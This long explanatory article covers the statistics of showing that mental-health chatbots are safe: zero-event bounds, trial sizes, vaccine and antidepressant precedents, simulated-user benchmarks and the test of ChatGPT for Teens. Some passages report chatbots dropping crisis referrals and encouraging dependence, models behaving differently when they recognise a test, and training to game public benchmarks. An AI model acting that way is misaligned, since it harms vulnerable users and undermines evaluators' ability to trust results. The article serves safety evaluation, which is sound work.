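By the rule of three, if none of n people has the event, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations without serious complications. In the published series he examined, no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel, but the upper limits ranged from 4 per 1,000 operations to 12 per 100. He called it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend an operation based on a single series like these.

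| People followed, none with the event | Upper limit on the rate | Cases per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 78 (Guingrich and Graziano's chatbot group) | 3.8% | about 38,000 |
| 981 (everyone who finished Fang and colleagues' trial) | 0.31% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

If none of the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial had a psychotic episode, the true rate could still be about 3,000 per million users. The same formula applies to a chatbot that gives no harmful reply in n test conversations, if the conversations are independent.

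That limit covers only the 28 days of the trial. Researchers usually express the rates of rare events per person-year, meaning one person followed for a year or 13 people followed for four weeks each. The 981 participants contributed about 75 person-years. At the American suicide rate of 14.4 per 100,000 people a year, the expected number of suicides in 75 person-years is 0.011, so a count of zero was almost certain. Even if the chatbot had multiplied the risk by 100, the chance of seeing no suicides would have been about one in three.

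### Should prior knowledge count?

The upper limit can look implausibly high. RAND estimated that 8.2 million young Americans ask chatbots for emotional help. If 3,000 in every million of them killed themselves within four weeks, about 25,000 would die in that time. According to the American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026), 6,402 Americans aged 10 to 24 died by suicide in all of 2024. That count is enough to reject such a high rate without a chatbot trial.

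Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that estimates should use this kind of knowledge. Their example is a contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see on a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent had one. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent for the new agent's rate. But a radiologist who expected the new agent to resemble the old one might have started with a best guess of 0.15 percent and been 95 percent sure the rate was below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients without a reaction, that radiologist should be 95 percent sure the rate is below 0.11 percent, about a sixteenth of the rule's limit.

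The answer depends on the starting belief. When Winkler and colleagues kept the same best guess but varied how firmly the radiologist held it, the limit rose as high as 0.4 percent. Starting beliefs that statisticians regard as neutral gave limits from almost zero to 1.8 percent. A radiologist can defend a starting belief with years of experience with a similar product. Companion chatbots have no comparable record, and a company and a worried parent could reasonably start from very different beliefs.

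National statistics fill in some of the missing information about suicide. RAND's survey suggests that about 13 percent of young people were seeking emotional help from chatbots in late 2024. If using chatbots this way had doubled their suicide risk, the overall rate for young people should have risen by about 13 percent. Instead, the rate at ages 15 to 24 fell from 13.6 per 100,000 in 2022 to 13.2 in 2024. This is evidence against a doubling among all such users, unless something else was pushing the rate down. But if the risk had doubled only among the 1 percent of young people who use chatbots most heavily, the overall rate would have risen by about 1 percent. Nobody would have noticed an increase that small, because the rate changed by more than that in eight of the ten years to 2024.

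Using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can also backfire by making an alarm easier to dismiss. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she was ill came out at 1.8 percent with the rule-of-three limit as the false-alarm rate, but 5.3 percent with the team's own best estimate. An app that flags suicidal messages would raise the same problem if its first alert came after months of correctly flagging nothing.

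### How many people would a suicide study need?

Because some users would die by suicide anyway, researchers need a comparison group without the chatbot. Suppose the usual rate, r₁, is 14 per 100,000 a year and the chatbot doubles it to r₂, or 28. For 80 percent power, the number of person-years needed in each group is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₂ − r₁)²

which is 7.84 × 0.00042 ÷ 0.00014², or 168,000. At that size, researchers would expect about 24 deaths in one group and 47 in the other. A four-week trial would need about 2.2 million people per group to reach the same total.

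The next table applies this formula to the rates for 2024 compiled by the American Association of Suicidology.

| Age | Suicides per 100,000 a year | Person-years per group to detect a doubling | Person-years per group to detect a 25 percent increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 14 | 2.3 | 1.02 million | 12.3 million |
| 15 to 19 | 9.4 | 250,000 | 3.0 million |
| 20 to 24 | 17.0 | 138,000 | 1.7 million |
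| All ages | 14.4 | 163,000 | 2.0 million |

Suicide is rarest among the youngest people, so a study of them would have to be the largest. A one-year trial that could detect a doubling of the suicide rate at ages 10 to 14 would have to enrol about one in ten American children of that age. To detect a 25 percent increase, it would need more children of that age than the country has. No ethics board would approve a trial of any size that relied on waiting for deaths.

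Suicide attempts are far more common. An estimated 700,000 Americans aged 12 to 17 attempted suicide in 2024, about 2.7 percent of the age group. At that rate, a study could detect a doubling by following about 900 teenagers per group for a year, which chatbot researchers could do. The 2.7 percent figure is uncertain, since the school survey described earlier put the share at one in ten.

Suicide attempts would then serve as a surrogate outcome, an easier-to-measure but imperfect stand-in for suicide deaths. American women and girls make about three attempts for every one by men and boys, but almost four times as many men and boys die by suicide. A chatbot dangerous mainly to boys might therefore add few attempts but a disproportionate number of deaths.

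### How the rotavirus vaccine trials missed a rare harm

Vaccine makers have run trials closer to the necessary scale. In August 1998, American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The vaccine had a rare side effect called intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. Even without the vaccine, 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 3,000 American children had this condition before their first birthday.

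Earlier trials had given a faint warning. The CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* describes 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, with five cases of intussusception among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant. If the vaccines had no effect, at least five of the six cases would fall in the larger, vaccinated group about 39 percent of the time. But the figures were also compatible with a risk anywhere from a quarter of the placebo group's to about 100 times as high as the placebo group's. An evaluation of the cases found no link, but the package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect as a precaution.

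By July 1999, the national reporting system for vaccine side effects had received 15 reports of intussusception. In *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the CDC calculated that 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose, given the 1.5 million doses infants had received. The reports did not exceed that number. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and 12 of the 15 infants had become ill within a week of a dose. Early data from California and Minnesota also suggested an increased risk, although neither study was large enough to be conclusive.

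The CDC recommended postponing vaccination before it had proof, and larger investigations later justified the decision. In the two weeks after the first dose, the risk was 20 to 30 times the normal level. Overall, the vaccine caused one or two cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999.

The makers of two successor vaccines then tested each in a trial of more than 60,000 infants before licensing. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial of one of them, Merck's RotaTeq. Most of the paper's authors worked for Merck. Staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9 percent of the infants. Specialists who did not know which infants had received the vaccine checked every possible case. After each confirmed case, an independent board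 compared the two groups and could recommend stopping the trial.

Merck also set a margin in advance: when the trial ended, the upper bound of the 95 percent confidence interval could not exceed ten times the placebo group's risk. The margin was this wide because the planners expected only about eight cases in 60,000 infants within 42 days of a dose, too few for a much stricter one. The continuous checks gave the infants more protection than the margin did. Heyse and colleagues simulated a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk and found that the checks would have stopped the trial at least 85 percent of the time. It helped that the planners knew when to look for cases, since most of RotaShield's had appeared within a week of a dose.

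In *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006), six of 34,035 vaccinated infants and five of 34,003 on placebo had intussusception within 42 days of a dose. The estimated relative risk was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. *Safety and efficacy of an attenuated vaccine against severe rotavirus gastroenteritis* (2006) reports six cases among 31,673 infants given the other vaccine, Rotarix, and seven among 31,552 on placebo. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.9 fewer cases per 10,000 infants to 2.2 more, so even a trial of this size could not quite exclude a risk as large as RotaShield's.

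Later evidence linked both vaccines to a much smaller risk. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* puts the risk at about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses of RotaTeq. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Monovalent rotavirus vaccine elevates intussusception risk* reports an estimate of 5.3 per 100,000 infants for Rotarix. At those rates, there would have been about half an extra case in the original RotaTeq trial and fewer than two in the Rotarix trial. A doctor could still sensibly recommend the vaccines, since RotaTeq prevented about 94 percent of hospital and emergency visits for the types of rotavirus it covers.

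Chatbot researchers would have a harder task. A doctor can confirm intussusception with a scan, and the extra cases cluster soon after a dose. Delusions are harder to define, and nobody knows when during months of chatting they would be most likely to begin.

### How antidepressant trials obscured suicidal behaviour

Severe harm can also go unrecognised in data that researchers have already collected. In Study 329, the drug company SmithKline Beecham compared the antidepressant paroxetine with an older drug, imipramine, and a placebo in depressed adolescents. In 2001, Keller and colleagues reported that paroxetine was safe and effective for these patients (HealthDay, 2015). Critics later concluded that the team had introduced new outcome measures and reversed its position on whether suicidal thoughts were related to the drug, according to MDedge's *Paroxetine found neither safe nor effective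 adolescent depression*.

Concern spread to other antidepressants, and the FDA gathered 24 placebo-controlled trials in children and adolescents. The companies had recorded similar events under different names, so the FDA could not simply add up their figures. In Study 329, for example, some suicidal events appeared as "emotional lability". Columbia University brought together specialists who reread the descriptions of possible events, without knowing which treatment each patient had received, and classified them by the same definitions.

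The FDA then pooled the reclassified events. None of the young people in the trials died by suicide, but about 4 percent of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with about 2 percent on placebo.

The FDA got a consistent count by recoding and enough cases to compare by pooling trials. In a trial with 100 children per group, rates of 4 and 2 percent would mean four cases against two, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Detecting a difference between those rates with 80 percent power would take about 1,140 children per group.

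An evaluator who counted only deaths would have found none in either group. If 2,000 children had taken an antidepressant in these trials, then by the rule of three, zero suicides would still be consistent with a rate as high as 1.5 per 1,000 over the few weeks that such trials last. So the absence of deaths does not show that the extra suicidal thoughts and behaviour were harmless, though those events do not show that the drugs cause suicides either.

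The pooled result may exaggerate the difference. Staff often recorded a suicidal event because a patient or parent mentioned it, and children with more side effects may have talked to staff more. The FDA found no increase in suicidal thoughts reported on the trials' depression questionnaires, but the questionnaires may have missed sudden crises between visits. Chatbot trials that rely on occasional questionnaires could miss such crises too.

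In 2004 the FDA ordered manufacturers to put its most prominent warning on antidepressants, and researchers still disagree about the consequences. Prescriptions for young people fell, and some studies linked the fall to more suicide attempts or deaths among depressed teenagers who went untreated. Critics replied that these studies mostly compared the years before and after the warning, when other things were changing too. Some also used drug poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts, although many poisonings have other causes. The dispute is about the warning's effects, so settling it either way would not overturn the finding of 4 versus 2 percent.

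In 2015, Joanna Le Noury and colleagues published *Restoring Study 329*, a reanalysis of the original data. Depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, and the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The team also found a clinically significant increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour among adolescents taking paroxetine. The original safety claim had been in the medical literature for 14 years, and outsiders needed the trial's records to check it properly. If a chatbot company publishes only the conclusions of its safety research, readers can't properly check those either.

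### When nobody recorded the events

A count of zero means little if researchers never asked about harm, and in trials of digital mental health tools it is often unclear whether they asked. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025), from the British medicines regulator, cites a review by Gómez Bergin and colleagues, which found that only 26 percent of the trials it covered reported adverse events in their main results paper. The trials were also inconsistent in how they judged whether an event was serious, expected or related to the product.

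The rule of three can allow for incomplete detection. If researchers would learn of only a share s of the events, the upper limit becomes 3/(n × s). Suppose they know of no psychotic episodes among 981 people but would hear about only one episode in ten. The limit then rises from about 3,000 per million to about 30,000. If they had no way of hearing about any episodes, s would be zero and the study would set no limit.

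Reviewers can make the same mistake when they combine trials. Suppose ten trials, each with 100 chatbot users, mention no severe harm. A reviewer who counts all 1,000 users would put the upper limit at 0.3 percent. If researchers had looked for severe harm among only 260 of them, the correct limit would be about 1.2 percent. Some of the other trials may have recorded adverse events without publishing them, so the reviewer should ask the researchers before counting those trials' participants.

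Researchers can make a finding of zero cases more informative by deciding in advance which events to count and asking everyone in both groups about them at fixed times. They also need to trace people who leave, because someone in a psychiatric hospital is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire. If five of the 1,558 people who left the MIT and OpenAI trial had done so because of a breakdown, the rate among everyone enrolled would have been about 2,000 per million, but there could still have been zero cases among those who finished.

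## What does a clean result on a test of a chatbot's replies show?

A clean result on a test of a chatbot's replies shows that the chatbot rarely responds badly to messages like the ones the testers sent. The number and variety of those messages determine how rare the test can show bad replies to be. The test doesn't directly measure what happens to users, because evaluators see only text.

### How simulated-user tests work

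A simulated-user test needs scenarios, someone or something to play the user, a way to score the replies and usually a pass mark. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated test, developed at the mental health company Spring Health, of how chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts. The test uses 100 personas, 90 with some level of suicide risk and 10 with none. Without the ten personas at no risk, a chatbot could do well by mentioning a crisis line in every reply. A language model plays each persona in two conversations of up to 30 turns. A second model answers up to 35 narrow questions about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human care. Testing one company's chatbot cost about $220 in May 2026.

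*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can do the scoring by having clinicians rate 90 conversations from an earlier version. Agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the model and their consensus, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, so outsiders might agree less. They gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism, so the study supports using a model to score conversations more than using one to play the person in crisis.

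Other tests focus on children. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports results from KORA, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) covering 25 risks. On average, models failed in nearly half the scenarios, and they scored 28 percent on handling mental health. Scores rose by an average of 26 points when testers told the model it was talking to a child of a specific age, so a good result may not apply to a child whose age the chatbot doesn't know. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents a more specialised benchmark for ages 7 to 11, and *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) presents one on spotting risks before they become explicit harm.

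KORA has also tested 11 apps through the screens that children see. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that 47 percent of 1,144 conversations received a failing grade. Each app's result for a single risk is much less informative than that overall figure, because it is based on only four conversations. An app that failed 53 percent of the time would still have no failures in four independent conversations about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

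Scenarios can also come from real events. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) turned 18 reported cases of severe harm into 2,160 scenarios and ran them on four models. A model judge classed 37 percent of the scored replies as making further harm more likely. The judge saw each reply without the preceding conversation, so it may have misread some.

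### How far should a clean sheet change our minds?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a result with no harmful replies should shift someone's beliefs. (Red-teaming means trying to provoke a system into failing.) Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply either to a fraction p₁ of prompts or to a smaller fraction p₀. If the prompts are independent, the chance of no harmful replies to n prompts is (1 − p₁)^n in the first case and (1 − p₀)^n in the second. Dividing one by the other gives

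factor = [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]^n

Like the Bayes factors described earlier, this number multiplies someone's prior odds that the chatbot has the higher rate. A factor near 0 strongly favours the lower rate.

Kaur uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The chance of getting no harmful replies is 0.999^520, or 0.594, if the harm rate is 0.001, and 0.9995^520, or 0.771, if it is 0.0005. A clean result is therefore 0.594 ÷ 0.771 = 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still put the chance of the higher one at 0.77 ÷ 1.77, or 44 percent, after a clean result.

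| Harm rates compared | Chance of a clean sheet with 520 prompts | Factor | Chance of the higher rate, starting from 50% | Prompts needed for a factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.5% or 7% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 59% or 77% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 95% or 97% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

When the higher rate is 1 percent, a clean result is strong evidence, favouring the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. However, the 14-to-1 ratio only compares two chosen rates, and even the lower one may not be safe. By the rule of three, the harm rate after 520 clean replies could still be almost 0.6 percent, or nearly 6,000 harmful replies per million similar prompts.

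The calculation assumes that each prompt is a fresh test, but test writers often produce many versions of the same request. If a chatbot handles one version well, it will probably handle the others well too. For prompts in families of m, with a correlation of ρ between results within a family, the effective number of prompts is roughly

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 274 independent ones. The evidence at the 1 percent rate then falls from 14:1 to about 4:1, or to about 2:1 with families of 25. Messages within a conversation depend on one another even more. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial rather than 100.

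Skilled testers can still learn a lot from a few trials. Suppose an expert can provoke a harmful reply from 90 percent of unsafe chatbots but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. A single attempt is then nine times as likely to fail on an acceptable chatbot as on an unsafe one (0.9 ÷ 0.1). To estimate the 90 percent figure, the expert must try the method on chatbots already known to be unsafe. Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testing methods detect them.

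However many prompts a test uses, its results put no upper bound on harm from the kinds of message it leaves out. A chatbot might respond perfectly to "I want to kill myself" and miss the same thought in slang, in Spanish or in a joke about not being around for exams. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks against more than 9,000 real messages and found that the prompts resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled the messages. This is partly by design, because the benchmarks imitate people trying to misuse a chatbot, but it makes them a poor guide to how a chatbot treats an unhappy teenager.

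### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), OpenAI promised "stronger built-in safety protections". It said it would automatically move users to the teen version if they gave their age as 13 to 17 or its system estimated that they were under 18. It also added parental alerts about eating disorders to its existing safety notifications, and said ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

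The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, had already tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it sent the same prompts from the same kinds of account, bringing the total across both rounds to more than 4,000. Its staff held the conversations in the actual product. Torney, who leads the Institute's assessments, explains in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that it works this way because connecting directly to the underlying model, as most evaluations do, leaves out safety filters, memory and parental controls.

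Some of ChatGPT's protections worked. It refused explicit sexual role-play, and Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that it generally gave no instructions that would help with suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. An evaluator who looked only for harmful instructions might have reported a nearly clean result.

The Institute also checked whether ChatGPT recognised when a teenager needed help. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought were warranted. Fowler (2026) compares the results with the earlier round in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Fowler works for the Institute, so the account is not independent. On prompts that clinical reviewers said called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 percent of replies before the launch and 23 percent after it. Referrals to a specific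 medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 percent, although ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

The fall in hotline referrals is probably too large to be chance. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that psychiatrists had marked 251 prompts as warranting a crisis resource. If the testers used each of these once per round and the results were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall would run from about 2 to 18 percentage points. But OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the teen mode. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both rounds would have helped separate them.

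ChatGPT also fell below the Youth AI Safety Institute's 95 percent threshold on three of the five severe harms that the Institute calls Red Lines, which include facilitating self-harm and reinforcing delusional beliefs. According to *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the Institute applies this threshold to detecting clear crisis disclosures and sets it high because a miss can be fatal. The threshold is a judgment about acceptable risk, like the margin in a trial. A chatbot that only just met it would miss 5,000 of every 100,000 clear disclosures. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a chatbot meets the threshold would take at least 59 independent disclosures without a miss, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

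OpenAI and the Institute disagree most sharply about parental alerts. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent without triggering an alert. Fowler counts four alerts in the wider testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The Institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a teenager's statements are.

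OpenAI told Axios that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. This could explain the pattern just as well as the Institute's theory, because accounts with weeks of history would have had time to link. The Institute replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without producing an alert, but "several hours" could be longer than that. Testers could settle the question by linking new accounts and confirming that the links were active before disclosing a crisis. Whichever explanation is right, a parent who sets up the feature during a crisis may not get alerts that evening.

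Testers also sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, with hints that the user was a teenager. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after testers repeatedly said they were 13. OpenAI told Axios that its age prediction deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some extra protections in the meantime. The test shows that a 13-year-old could use the chatbot for a week without being switched to the teen version, but a week is too short to show that the system never works.

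On crisis referrals, OpenAI said that its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources appearing to users under 18 during the same period. Those data come from real conversations, which is an advantage over scripted prompts. But the number of hotline resources shown would also rise if more teenagers were in distress or if OpenAI had identified more accounts as belonging to minors. The relevant figure is how often ChatGPT made a referral when one was warranted.

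Common Sense Media (2026) lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the Institute's funders, and says that the Institute has complete editorial independence. The Institute therefore takes money from both a competitor of OpenAI and a foundation connected to it. Publishing every prompt and reply would let outsiders judge the scoring.

### Failures that appear later in a conversation

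A chatbot whose first reply is excellent can still give a poor fifth reply. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. Each began with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help in 99.7 percent of them. A test of only the first reply would have produced an almost perfectly clean result.

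The scripted user then declined up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually kept going through all ten. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. Chatbots that stopped sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support. In all five cases where the team tested two consecutive versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner, so evaluators should not assume that a clean result for one version holds for the next.

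The prompts probably explain part of the difference between the 99.7 percent here and the missed referrals in the test of ChatGPT for Teens. Nepal and colleagues opened with plain statements about wanting to die, whereas the Institute's prompts also covered eating disorders and self-harm. Nepal and colleagues also connected directly to the models, without the instructions and filters that an app may add. Neither test gives a referral rate that applies to chatbots in general.

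The emotional pressure in a conversation can matter as well as its length. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) includes 100 multi-turn conversations in which the risk depends on what the user said earlier. Even the best-performing model often scored badly when the simulated teenager appealed to the relationship, for example by invoking loyalty or secrecy.

Changes over weeks are even harder to test. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 110 people who talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. Over time, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions and more often set boundaries or referred them elsewhere. Each reply might pass a test on its own, and more referrals may be a good thing, but a person who confides in a chatbot for a month might notice it asking fewer questions. VERA-MH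 could not detect such a change because it treats every conversation as new. Short tests can also underrate a product if a safeguard, such as OpenAI's parental alerts, works only on established accounts.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which would make a clean result less informative.

### Does a better reply mean a safer user?

The reply is a surrogate outcome, because evaluators score what the chatbot writes in place of what happens to the user. Surrogate outcomes have misled doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more patients died on them than on the placebo.

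A chatbot that tells a suicidal teenager how to die has failed, whatever the teenager does next, and no trial is needed to show it. The effect on users of softer qualities, such as warmth, persistence and referral, is much less certain. None of the simulated-user tests described here followed a real user afterwards, and clinicians who agree about a reply can all be wrong about its effect. KORA acknowledges that a low score indicates a risk but does not prove that a child was harmed. By the same reasoning, a high score does not prove that a child was safe.

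Naming a hotline helps only if the user contacts someone and the contact does some good. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them a crisis line. Suppose one in ten would call. If one chatbot names a hotline in 95 percent of crises and another in 75 percent, the 20-point gap would lead to only two more calls per 100 crises. Those two calls could save lives, but evaluators can't tell from the score whether they would.

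Correlations within a benchmark don't show how replies affect users either. Herlin reports that how often a model directs children to a trusted adult strongly predicts its overall KORA score. But that score also comes from judging replies, so the correlation shows only that models that do well on one part of the test tend to do well on the rest. Avoiding human-like behaviour was almost unrelated to the score, although many researchers suspect that such behaviour encourages dependence.

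The best available evidence on how a chatbot's replies affect its users comes from Kirk and colleagues' trial of adults. Warmer versions of a model increased signs of dependency but left average emotional health unchanged, so a score that penalised a chatbot for acting like a companion would have predicted the first outcome but not the second. No comparable trial has tested this in children.

A useful next trial would compare ways of responding to people who decline help. Nepal and colleagues found that only 2 percent of replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Researchers could randomly assign consenting users to a chatbot that repeats its referral or to one that also asks what is stopping them, with human support available to both groups. They would check whether users contacted anyone within a week and how distressed they were a month later. They would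 need about 3,000 people in crisis per group to detect an increase from 7.5 to 9.5 percent in the share who contact someone, with 80 percent power, so the trial would probably require a chatbot company's cooperation.

Companies could also score conversations they have already stored and later ask the users how they are doing. That would be cheaper, but people in deeper trouble draw different replies from the chatbot, so an excellent reply might be followed by a bad outcome it didn't cause.

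To validate a whole scoring system, researchers would need several trials, including some with teenagers, in which the chatbot versions that scored better also left users better off by a predictable amount. They would also have to keep checking that this held, because companies can train their chatbots to do well on a known test. Belli and colleagues acknowledge this risk for VERA-MH, whose 100 personas are public. A chatbot could learn to respond well to those personas without becoming safer for real users.

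## Can usage figures and incident reports show that harm is absent?

Usage figures and incident reports come from real people, unlike tests with simulated users, but they cannot show on their own that a chatbot does no harm. A company can count the users who seem to be in crisis, and a support group can collect accounts from people who believe a chatbot harmed them. Neither source shows how many of those people would have been just as unwell without the chatbot.

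### How many ChatGPT users seem to be in crisis

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week, 0.07 percent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and poor judgement), 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one category.

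Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, converted the first two shares into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million weekly users. They noted that nobody outside OpenAI had validated the figures. Ten months after OpenAI published its estimates, they had no newer ones to use. ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so an unchanged 0.15 percent would now be more than 1.5 million people. This is only a projection, since OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods and users changed.

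OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) puts average use at under 15 minutes a day and adds that under 2 percent of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. The low average suggests that most teenagers have limited exposure, but 2 percent of a million teenagers is 20,000, and any harm that builds up with use would be concentrated among them. The figures also depend on OpenAI identifying teenagers correctly. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* points out that outsiders don't know how well it detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age.

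The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) that when ChatGPT reminded teenagers to take a break, nearly half paused or ended the conversation within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work, but some of those teenagers would have stopped within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random half of eligible users.

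### Missed cases and false alarms

An automated system that searches for rare crises will miss some and will flag some people who are not in crisis. The share of users it flags is

flagged share = (true rate × share of cases detected) + ((1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate)

When the true rate is tiny, the second part can be as large as the first, because almost everyone is in the group that can produce false alarms. Suppose a system flags 0.07 percent of users. The true rate could be any of these:

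| Share of real cases detected | False alarms among everyone else | True cases per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 1,400 |
| 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 750 |
| 80% | 5 in 10,000 | 250 |
| any share | 7 in 10,000 | 0 |

In the last row, the whole figure consists of false positives, even though the system classifies 99.93 percent of users correctly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It may have corrected its estimates for these errors, but readers can't check because the announcement gives neither the false positive rate nor the false negative rate.

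Measuring the missed cases takes a lot of work. If a system detects half of the cases and flags 0.07 percent of users, the cases it misses make up about another 0.07 percent. Reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 1,400 randomly chosen unflagged users to find one missed case, and of about 140,000 to find 100. They could find cases faster by focusing on conversations that the system almost flagged, but they would learn little about people who express distress in ways the system doesn't recognise. No method that relies on conversations would detect someone who is severely deluded but asks ChatGPT only for recipes.

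Even if OpenAI's figures were exactly right, they would not show what ChatGPT causes. The rate of suicidal conversations could be low because few users are suicidal, or because suicidal users don't tell the chatbot. It could be high because the chatbot drives people to despair, or because people already in despair turn to it at night when nobody else is awake. If ChatGPT then persuaded some of them to get help, it could have a protective effect even though the rate was high.

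Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If teenagers learn that mentioning suicide brings up a hotline number or alerts a parent, some will stop mentioning it, and the rate of mentions will fall even though they are as distressed as before. OpenAI also estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines had become 65 to 80 percent less common after an update. This estimate covers only the replies, so it has the same limits as the simulated-user tests.

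### Comparing observed cases with expected cases

Vaccine regulators face a similar problem, because some people fall ill or die soon after a vaccination by coincidence. They compare the observed number of cases with the number expected if the vaccine had no effect, as the CDC did with the early reports about RotaShield.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and the base rate of suicide among people like them is 10 per 100,000 a year. The expected number of deaths in a year is

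10,000,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 1,000

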